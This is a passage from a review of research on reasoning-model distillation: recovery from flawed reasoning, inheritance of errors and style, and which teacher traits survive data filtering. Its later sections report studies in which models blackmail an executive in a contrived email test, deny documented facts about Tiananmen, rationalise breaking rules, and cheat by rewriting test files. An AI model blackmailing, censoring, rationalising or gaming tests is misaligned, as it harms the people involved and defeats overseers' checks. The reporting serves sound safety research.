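The amount of training data also affects recovery, though mainly its consistency. LIMO-32B, fine-tuned on only 817 carefully chosen examples, had the worst recovery of the 15 models. When Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on 600 to 800 such examples, recovery varied widely between checkpoints (versions saved during training) that had similar accuracy. With 8,000 or more examples, it varied little.

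Reinforcement learning largely repaired the inherited weakness. Li and Goyal applied it to the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter students of AM-Thinking-32B after more fine-tuning had stopped helping. Recoverability improved by between 15.3% and 28.9%, compared with between 5.4% and 7.6% for accuracy, and the gap to the other teachers' students closed.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning shows a model only successful reasoning, while in reinforcement learning the model also makes failed attempts and earns a reward when it recovers from them. They did not test this, and their other results are mixed. Two models made by applying reinforcement learning to the small R1-Qwen model recover 82% and 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the original. But AM-Thinking-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, recovers poorly.

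A direct test would compare reinforcement learning with and without the failed attempts, and with attempts that begin from bad reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, did something close to the last of these, using a model's own errors. They worked with the same small R1-Qwen model and problems that it solved at least 121 times in 128 attempts. Such problems teach a model little, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is

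$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.22 at $p=0.95$ and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $p=0.5$. So the researchers took one of the rare wrong traces for each problem, cut it off where about half of the model's continuations would still succeed, and started the training attempts from there.

Training a model on wrong beginnings raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. It also improved recovery. When Kim and colleagues started each model from the first 30% of one of its own wrong traces, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model and by 6.5 points for the one trained on wrong beginnings.

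A third model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems it solved about half the time, lost 16.9 points. It must have failed often during training, so failing is evidently not enough for a model to learn to recover. Practice at continuing from a bad start seems to matter more, at least for this one small model in mathematics.

Training on wrong beginnings made the model less likely to follow good reasoning. The first 30% of a correct trace raised the original model's accuracy by 20.0 points, but raised the trained model's accuracy by only 12.1. Training a model not to rely on the reasoning it is given may therefore reduce the benefit of giving it good reasoning.

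### When recovery becomes unlikely

Several 2026 studies examined where a model's own reasoning fails and whether the model can still recover. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro judge each step in the small R1-Qwen model's traces on competition mathematics. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. The model then usually continued with steps that made sense individually but built on the mistake.

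Zhu and colleagues also restarted the model several times from the last valid step before the mistake. In just over 20% of the failed traces, at least one restart reached the correct answer. In the rest, removing the mistake was not enough, perhaps because the problem was too hard or the approach was already poor.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, restarted Qwen3-4B from ten points along each of its failed traces on the 2026 AIME. In the traces they show, the model often succeeded from the early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at later points and stayed low. Inserting "Wait" or the unrelated word "turtle" into the reasoning made almost no difference. Sending the same text as a new user message worked much better.

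"Wait" may help a model notice that a passage is about something else, as in von Recum and colleagues' tests, but not find an error in reasoning it takes to be its own. But part of the improvement from a user message may simply come from more attempts reaching an answer. In Jeon and colleagues' main experiments, the message asked the model to solve the problem concisely, and attempts that ended without an answer counted as failures.

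When a model rewrites the last part of its own reasoning, it is more likely to repeat a correct answer than a wrong one. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut models' traces at 75% of their length and had the same model write the rest again. All five models repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. On the 2025 AIME, it repeated 95.5% of its correct answers but also most of its wrong ones (61.7%). These figures don't show how often models recovered from mistakes, because a changed answer can still be wrong.

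The difference is still useful for choosing between answers. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that the model's first answer is correct with probability $\pi$. Let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the probabilities that it repeats a correct and a wrong answer. If only repeated answers count as votes, the correct one wins in the long run when $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, or

$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

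The threshold is about 25% with the science figures, while an ordinary majority vote needs more than 50%. Iwase and colleagues typically matched ordinary voting's best accuracy with a fifth to a quarter of the tokens across the models and benchmarks.

### When the mistake comes from another model

Only a few of these experiments gave a model another model's mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues had each provider rewrite its own correct trace to include one fatal error and omit the final answer, then gave the rewritten trace to receivers that had answered the question correctly on their own. The receivers switched to a wrong answer 49.2% of the time on GSM8K word problems and 29.9% of the time on CommonsenseQA's everyday questions. Correct traces, which included the final answer, fixed 73.2% of the receivers' own errors on GSM8K and 74.0% on CommonsenseQA.

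The harm from a flawed trace depended mostly on the provider. On the word problems, flawed traces from Phi4-Reasoning misled receivers 77% of the time, compared with only 15% for those from DeepSeek-R1-14B. Correct traces fixed 49% to 99% of a receiver's errors, depending mostly on the receiver. These results may overstate the harm, because the prompt told receivers to answer using the logic provided, and about a quarter of the flawed traces that annotators agreed on were incoherent.

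Von Recum and colleagues also used another model's errors, written by Qwen2.5-32B, but their receivers mostly recovered. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning. These were reasoning models with room to check what they had read, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues' receivers were general-purpose models that had to answer from the trace. However, a wrong step made the remaining reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models.

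Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and all of it comes from tasks with checkable answers. The leading models of late 2026 may recover much better, but AM-Thinking-32B's results are a reason not to assume this from their benchmark scores. The distractions are also artificial. A model can spot reasoning about a different question by comparing it with the prompt, but that comparison won't reveal a plausible mistake in reasoning about the question it was asked.

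## Do students inherit the errors in a teacher's traces, or mainly their form?

Students mainly inherit the form of a teacher's traces, such as their length, stock phrases and the way one step follows another. False steps do little harm when the student can solve the problem without the trace, but they can remove most of the benefit of training on traces when the student needs the trace to work out its answer.

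Because the fine-tuning loss treats true and false tokens alike, only experiments can show what the student picks up.

### Altered numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 correctly answered mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then made several damaged versions of the traces and trained a new copy of the model on each. They also trained one copy on an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

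| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Both the structure and the content of the traces affected how much the student gained from training, despite the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Shuffling all the steps eliminated the gain. Traces with wrong answers gave only two thirds of the normal gain, and traces with 70% of their digits replaced gave just over half. These fractions are rough because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

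A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of valid steps, so the altered digits are the harder test. Even these errors are unusually easy to ignore, because they are random. If each digit has a 70% chance of being swapped for a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$0.3+\frac{0.7}{10}=0.37$$

and each of the other nine with probability 0.07. A student that learns these frequencies will still find the correct digit the most likely. When all the digits are random, the correct one has no advantage, which probably explains why accuracy collapsed to 2.7%. A consistent error would be different. If the teacher wrote "17 × 4 = 58" every time, 58 would be the most likely continuation.

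The students trained on shuffled steps also produced disordered reasoning. More than 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The students referred to calculations they had never made.

Hu, Lu and colleagues report in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* that this kind of training brought notable gains in reasoning with fewer than 920 examples. That is too few to teach much mathematics, so the student probably knew most of it already and learned to use it in long chains of reasoning.

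### Checking the steps separately from the answer

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, chose question-answering tasks where a program can check every step of a trace, which isn't possible in most datasets. In one of them, CoTemp QA, a passage lists a person's jobs with their dates, and the question asks which other job the person held while working at a certain university. A correct trace first states how the two periods relate, for instance that one falls during the other, and then quotes the fact that answers the question.

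Bhambri and colleagues built one training set with correct traces and another with traces in which both steps were false. Both sets had correct final answers. They did the same for MARCO, which contains real search queries, and bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises. The table shows the students' accuracy on the final answers, in per cent.

| Test and student | No traces | Correct traces | False traces |
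|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on false traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. However, training on correct traces clearly beat training on bare answers in only one case, so in the others there was little benefit for false traces to reduce.

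The students learned the false steps. On bAbI, the Qwen student trained on false traces never retrieved the right facts in its own trace, yet it answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. Even after training on correct traces, the correctness of a student's answer was only loosely connected to the correctness of its trace. Bhambri and colleagues found that, with this training, the student gave a correct answer after a faulty trace on 71.5% of the bAbI questions, and a correct answer after a correct trace on only 22.6%.

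They also ran a chi-squared test on the students trained with false traces and found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. Their conclusion that the two are independent goes too far, since a test can miss a weak link. Their headline figure, that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, is hard to interpret because it partly reflects how seldom the traces were correct at all. On the job questions, the two smaller students trained on correct traces named the right relation less than half the time.

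The kind of trace mattered more. For all but one of the student models, DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the highest accuracy on the job questions, and the short traces that a program had verified gave the lowest. But one hundred people, each shown one kind of trace, rated R1's traces the hardest to follow and generally gave the verified ones the highest ratings for clarity.

### Traces from the wrong problem

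Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, went further and gave students traces from different problems. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another. One problem is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees per marsh and facts about each manatee's organs. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the whole derivation. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22.

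The training problems took at most 15 operations to solve. For the swapped version, the researchers paired each problem with the trace of another, randomly generated problem. In other versions, they scrambled only the tokens in the first part of the trace, or removed the trace. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
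|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid derivation, yet it answered 81.7% of ordinary problems correctly. Most of these problems were short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine, and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems it did little better than always answering 0, which would score about 15%.

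The model with no traces did slightly better than the swapped model and failed at about the same point, so the swapped traces evidently didn't help. Both models had to calculate the answer within their twelve layers, which have room for only a few operations. Longer calculations need the trace as working memory, and a swapped trace holds only another problem's results. Puduppully and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for this pattern.

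The scrambled traces show that an invalid trace can still be useful. No trace from these models passed the checks either, but with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved three quarters of the 15-operation problems, while the model without traces solved a quarter. The scrambled sentences still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest formed a normal calculation.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached correct answers through invalid traces. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, nearly half of these invalid traces were malformed. Most of the others used a wrong quantity that didn't change the answer, either because it led to the same value or because the model later multiplied it by zero. Such coincidences are much more common with only 23 possible values than in ordinary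 arithmetic, so 31.6% probably overstates the rate for other tasks.

### Learning from problems the teacher can't solve

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) reports what seems to be the most extreme case of learning without correct content. Students trained on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts ended up about as accurate as students trained on problems the teacher always solved.

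They used on-policy distillation, so the students wrote the traces themselves. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, as before, the teacher's score for token $t_j$ is

$$a_j=\log q(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})-\log p(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. The student therefore never copies the teacher's failed solution. A teacher that fails a problem can also be right about most of the steps. A teacher that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve a 100-step problem in only about 13% of attempts ($0.98^{100}\approx0.13$), even though nearly all its guidance on individual steps is good. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a student imitates false steps.

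*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding with other problems and teachers. A Qwen3-1.7B student gained 13.7 points on six competition benchmarks after training on problems that its teacher had failed, and 13.4 points after training on problems the teacher had solved. With a different teacher, Qwen3-8B, the student gained 1.2 and 0.2 points respectively. The choice of teacher affected the student's gains far more than whether the teacher could solve the training problems.

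Li, Kong and colleagues argue that the best teacher shares its origin with the student. Their most successful teachers started from the same base model as their students, usually from the student's own weights, and then went through reinforcement learning. Such a teacher brought a student close to its own level in mathematics, and also in programming even when all the training problems were mathematical. Light-R1-14B, a stronger teacher with a different base model, produced a much weaker student. But it was twice the student's size, while the more successful teacher was the same size as the student, so origin may not be the only reason.

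Yang and colleagues' results qualify this claim. The teacher behind the 13-point gains had 4 billion parameters and did not share a base model with its student. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student taught its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling nothing, although DeepSeek had trained both in the same way. That fits *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which finds that the two models need compatible thinking patterns and that the teacher must also have abilities the student lacks. A shared origin probably helps with compatibility, and the teacher's further training supplies the abilities. Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't contradict the finding that shared origin helps abilities spread to other subjects.

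In these experiments, the student still seems to learn a way of working more than a set of solutions. Yang and colleagues improved a student by changing only where its teacher was uncertain in a trace, matching a more successful teacher while keeping the original teacher's preferences among tokens. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), a Qwen3-4B student improved even when its teacher had read a worked solution to a different problem, but the student got worse when the teacher had seen only the correct answer.

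### Style as a separate inheritance

Length and backtracking are the easiest habits to measure. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on QwQ's traces. Before training, it wrote an average of 825 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME and never used phrases such as "Wait". Afterwards, it averaged 15,902 tokens and used such phrases 261 times per response. The trained model averaged only 3,972 tokens on the easier MATH-500 test, so it had not learned to write a fixed length.

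Neither backtracking phrases nor longer output seems to produce the gain in accuracy by itself. A student trained on traces without the backtracking phrases still averaged 63.0% accuracy. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps from the traces, the student wrote nine times as much as the original model but scored lower, at 53.5%.

Puduppully and colleagues found that students also copy the amount of unnecessary work in the traces they learn from. Models trained on the shortest possible derivations wrote equally short ones for 99.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with only 40% for models trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. The short derivations largely reflect the training data, though a reader might take them as a sign of careful planning.

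In on-policy distillation, the teacher's corrections may even focus mostly on style. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) finds that they are about 3.5 times as large for style-related words as for mathematical ones. A student can also pick up phrases that make no sense given its own input. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), the teacher had access to a worked solution during training, and the students later referred to "the given solution" when they had only the question.

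Agents inherit habits of action in a similar way. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained on its output. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but less evenly. Its successful attempts overlapped with the teacher's only slightly more than its failed ones did (0.204 against 0.193), so copying the teacher's actions was little indication of success.

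There is only indirect evidence that students inherit language mixing. DeepSeek presumably filtered out mixed-language traces because it expected its students to copy them. Li, Cao and colleagues also tested their students on school mathematics in several languages. The original Qwen model scored 42.3%, and one teacher, QwQ, scored only 19.1%. After training on traces from QwQ or R1, students scored between 30% and 39%. They had lost some ability in other languages, but that doesn't mean they mixed languages in their traces.

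Many models also misstate who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did so, most often claiming to come from OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One would expect this if developers often train on those companies' outputs.

But a model calling itself by the wrong name is weak evidence that it learned from another model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) notes that Phi-4, openly designed for distillation from GPT, did not show the most identity confusion. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models without reasoning traces often failed to identify themselves clearly, whereas four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials. A model may also have learned a famous chatbot's name from the web. A better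 test would train two copies of a student on the same traces, with the teacher's name removed from one set, and compare what they call themselves.

### When false steps do harm

A simple way to judge the risk from faulty traces is to see how much traces help, by comparing students trained with and without them. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, traces seldom helped, and false steps usually did little harm. On long iGSM problems, correct traces helped greatly, and swapping them removed nearly all of the benefit. By this measure, the school word problems in *The Distillation Game* should be a risky case, because nearly all of the small Llama model's accuracy there came from traces.

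False content should also matter more when the student has something new to learn. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) trained a model only on a teacher's responses to questions it could already answer. The model became more accurate but did not clearly become able to solve new problems. DeepSeek's R1 student did become able to solve new problems, and it probably also gained new knowledge from its teacher's responses. If a student can learn new facts from a teacher's traces, it can presumably pick up errors from them too.

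On-policy distillation may be less likely to pass on a teacher's errors, because it seems to pass on little knowledge of any kind. In a synthetic test, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that students reached more than 95% accuracy on a new skill but never more than about 30% on tasks that required unfamiliar facts.

None of these experiments trained a student on many traces containing the same plausible error. Imitation should do the most harm in that case, and a real teacher with a gap in its knowledge could easily produce such traces.

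Developers commonly keep only the traces that end in the correct answer, as DeepSeek did. This filter would have passed every false trace in Bhambri and colleagues' training data, because all of them came with correct answers. It also didn't prevent Li and Goyal's students from inheriting poor recovery from AM-Thinking-32B. A trace's structure is also a poor check. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used structure alone to predict whether answers were correct. They were right up to 70.5% of the time, but could identify only about 8% of the false steps.

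Checking the arithmetic would catch more errors, but not all. On the hardest iGSM problems, 384 of the 750 invalid traces that led to correct answers were well formed and free of arithmetic mistakes. The program detected them only by comparing each step with the problem.

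## Which habits of a teacher survive filtering of the training data?

A teacher's broad tendencies often survive filtering. If the teacher tends to role-play, sound distressed or repeat Chinese state media, its student can pick this up even after the developer deletes every training example that visibly shows it. Narrower habits, such as tampering with a test file, can disappear if the developer finds and deletes every instance. Where deletion fails, having another model answer a few of the prompts has worked much better.

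Most of the evidence comes from informal posts published in 2026. These posts rely heavily on automated raters, language models that score other models' responses.

### Changing the teacher but not the prompts

In a research update from June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering often fails to remove unwanted traits from Gemini models. The team studied three traits:

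- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The team asked models to summarise 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often they expressed doubt in their traces or answers.
- Blackmail came from a contrived test in which a model handling a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage.
- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses, on a scale from 0 to 10, when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

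Gemini 3 Flash shows all three after its normal fine-tuning, and Ai2's Olmo 3 does not. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses showed date confusion and blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's data did not. When Kimi or GLM was the teacher, the student's scores also moved towards the teacher's. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the responses. The team did not test whether the traits came from the traces or from the final answers.

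A model may also avoid blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity. That probably explains Olmo's low score, since its traces almost never mention the possibility. It doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. After training on Olmo's data, Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often, but it was the least likely of the students to act on it.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual training prompts to Olmo's, regardless of which model wrote the responses. The cause may be Gemini's prompts themselves, or frustrated responses that only those prompts provoke.

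### Why deletion did so little

The team then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases and involved role-play in 540. For each group, the team tried replacing the responses and deleting the prompts.

Date confusion disappeared when the responses to the date prompts came from Olmo and all the others came from Gemini, and it came back when the two sources were swapped. Swapping the responses to the role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. Deleting either group of prompts, instead of replacing the responses, had almost no effect.

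This may be because deletion removes the teacher's example without providing another. When the student is given a similar prompt, it has to generalize from the rest of the training data, which the same teacher wrote. Replacement gives the student examples of a different behaviour on the prompts where the behaviour matters.

A simple invented model shows how this could work. Suppose the probability of the trait is

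$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+s)}}$$

where $g$ is the influence of the general training data and $s$ is the influence of the selected prompts. Let $g$ be 2 if Gemini wrote the general data and −2 if the responses are Olmo's. Let $s$ be 4 for Gemini's responses, −4 for Olmo's and 0 if the developer deletes the prompts. The probabilities are then:

| Selected prompts | Gemini elsewhere | Olmo elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
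| Gemini's responses | 99.8% | 88% |
| Deleted | 88% | 12% |
| Olmo's responses | 12% | 0.2% |

When the rest of the training data contains Gemini's responses, deleting the selected prompts lowers the probability of the trait by only 12 points, while replacing the responses to those prompts lowers it by 88. The selected prompts influence the trait more, but the general data is enough to produce it when no other data counteracts it.

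The team suggests that the student blackmails because it inherits a willingness to role-play and so plays along with the contrived scenario. If so, examples without any blackmail could pass on that willingness, and a filter looking for blackmail would miss them.

Nearly every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail, including some chosen for refusals or for mentions of a simulation. Blackmail increased even when Gemini answered just 89 prompts on which one of the models had refused a request (less than 1% of the data) and Olmo answered the rest. But only the date prompts changed date confusion more than one would expect from the number of responses replaced.

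### What might cause the leak

The update considers several explanations for why filtering fails, and the experiments make some of them unlikely for date confusion and blackmail. Gemini's pretraining can't have permanently set these traits, because they disappear when the student learns from Olmo's data. The prompts alone can't be the cause either, since the same prompts produced different results with different teachers.

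A hidden signal is another possibility, but the known cases mostly involve a teacher and student that share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, which doesn't look like simple copying.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. The filter may miss mild versions of the behaviour, such as a trace in which the teacher hesitates briefly over a date, and the student may generalize from these. Or the student may infer from thousands of ordinary responses what kind of assistant would write them, and adopt that assistant's other habits. When the team randomly replaced more and more of Olmo's responses with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly, which fits either explanation. However, the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so the student probably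 isn't adopting a single "Gemini" character.

A related experiment on Olmo 3 gives some support to the idea of an assistant character. Researchers ranked about 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, then removed the top 10% or 25%. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Many of the behaviours also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. When the researchers removed all bold formatting from the training data, the model still used bold just as often.

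Refusal was the main exception, since removing the highest-ranked examples did reduce it. But the starting model had been trained on assistant-style text before fine-tuning, so some of these behaviours may not have come from the fine-tuning data.

### Repeating the test with open models

A researcher outside DeepMind repeated parts of its study with open models. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same kind of Olmo data, and students from other model families trained on the responses. The table shows the results and whether the models wrote reasoning traces.

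| Trait | Teacher | Student | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-9B base | Off | Transferred, mostly in mild form, despite filtering |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | On | Rose from about 5% to 26% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-9B base | On | No transfer (0–1%) |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.2 3B base | On | No clear transfer (at most about 3%) |
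| Censorship | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B base | Off | About 35% false denials after filtering, against 1% before training |

The blackmail result closely matches DeepMind's. Gemma 4 blackmailed in nearly every run, and the Nemotron student did so in 116 of 450. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with ones from a Qwen model that blackmails only 2% of the time lowered the rate to 8.7%. That is still above the Qwen model's own rate, but well below the 21% to 31% across the three unfiltered training runs.

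The two failures don't show that those students resisted the trait. The Llama model was too small to take part coherently in the scenario, and nearly half of its responses in one test broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario but treated the affair as a private matter. Nemotron had already been trained as a chat assistant, unlike the Qwen base model, but it's unclear whether this explains their different results.

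To filter out negative emotion, the researcher deleted all 1,011 examples in which a rater found any distress. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for distress, higher than a student trained on a Llama model's responses. Combining several passes of the rater nearly doubled the number of deleted examples but lowered the score only to 0.63.

To test whether the Qwen student expressed distress because it identified as Gemma and imitated text it had seen about Gemma, the researcher removed all responses that mentioned Google or its models and trained a new student. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much distress. This also differs from DeepMind's result, where the choice of teacher had little effect on negative emotion. The two studies used different students, teachers and raters, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

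Date confusion has not been tested outside DeepMind. None of the possible teachers, including three recent Gemini models, showed it on a shorter version of the test.

Censorship is the most surprising habit to survive filtering. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, the Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics found only four examples among the 20,000 used for training, and the student still denied about 35%. The researcher then added 660 prompts about China to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen had answered those prompts, and about 5% when a more honest Gemma model had.

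In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no transfer of censorship. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek V4 Flash's responses to financial reasoning problems. To measure censorship, they paired sensitive questions about China with similar questions about other countries, such as a question about Tiananmen with one about the Gwangju uprising in South Korea. Four models from different American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

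On political questions, DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher for China than for the matched cases. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells specialised models, so a finding that distillation is safe suits its business, but the company has published its data and evaluation code.

The two results are compatible. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned how to answer political questions, and there was little in the financial problems to change its answers. The Llama model had not been trained as an assistant, so it learned from Qwen how to answer almost everything. A student may therefore be most likely to pick up a teacher's habits when the teacher provides the student's first training as an assistant, though the experiments also differ in model size and subject.

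The negative-emotion and censorship results show that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's final answers alone. A developer who removes the teacher's reasoning traces but keeps its answers may therefore still pass on the teacher's habits.

### Learning to rationalise

Some habits are tendencies in the reasoning itself, such as motivated reasoning, in which a model settles on an action and then constructs an argument that the rules permit it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) tested whether students learn this habit from a teacher's traces and answers.

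The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles over guaranteed payoffs, and it sometimes rationalised its choices. It wrote three sets of training data. The first contained dilemmas in which the rules required the guaranteed option. The second was 10% such dilemmas and 90% everyday tasks. The third contained dilemmas in which the rules allowed either option.

Students trained on this teacher's responses learned to rationalise breaking the rule, and this could happen even with the third set, where a filter for broken rules would have found nothing to remove. A reader might still have noticed the habit in the teacher's preference for gambles or in its arguments for them.

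Koghuashvili confirmed the transfer in Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The teacher was also made from Qwen3.5-9B, so a hidden signal could have contributed to the transfer in that student, but this is less likely for the other two. The result matters because developers commonly train a strong teacher with reinforcement learning and then copy its abilities into smaller models, which may copy its rationalisations too.

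### Cheating that passes an outcome filter

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task for measuring it exactly. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 42 from 3, 5 and 9 with (5 + 9) × 3. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can also change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything.

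OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions with summaries of its reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. This filter removed honest failures but kept solutions that passed by cheating, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200.

After fine-tuning, the students almost never cheated. Cheating became common only after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when the researchers first fine-tuned it on o4-mini's solutions, it cheated in 96.3% of cases after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the student between the two stages would have missed the problem.

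The student also copied a method o4-mini had sometimes used, cheating almost entirely by rewriting the test. A smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead. The habit carried over in a different form to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The cheating code often just returned the answers the visible tests expected.

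Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after the same training as the other students. Three smaller models were trained on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. They learned to cheat sooner when that share was higher.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Its honest success rate reached about 78%, the highest with any of the interventions they tried.

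Here the trait came from a few examples that showed it openly, and a program could find all of them by checking each solution against the original numbers and target. The rest of the data was ordinary arithmetic, which apparently didn't make the student more likely to cheat. In DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, the student could pick up the trait from the rest of the teacher's responses.

However, selecting honest answers is not always enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required writing special cases, and it wrote them 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand and trained the same model on the remaining 146, with the instruction removed.

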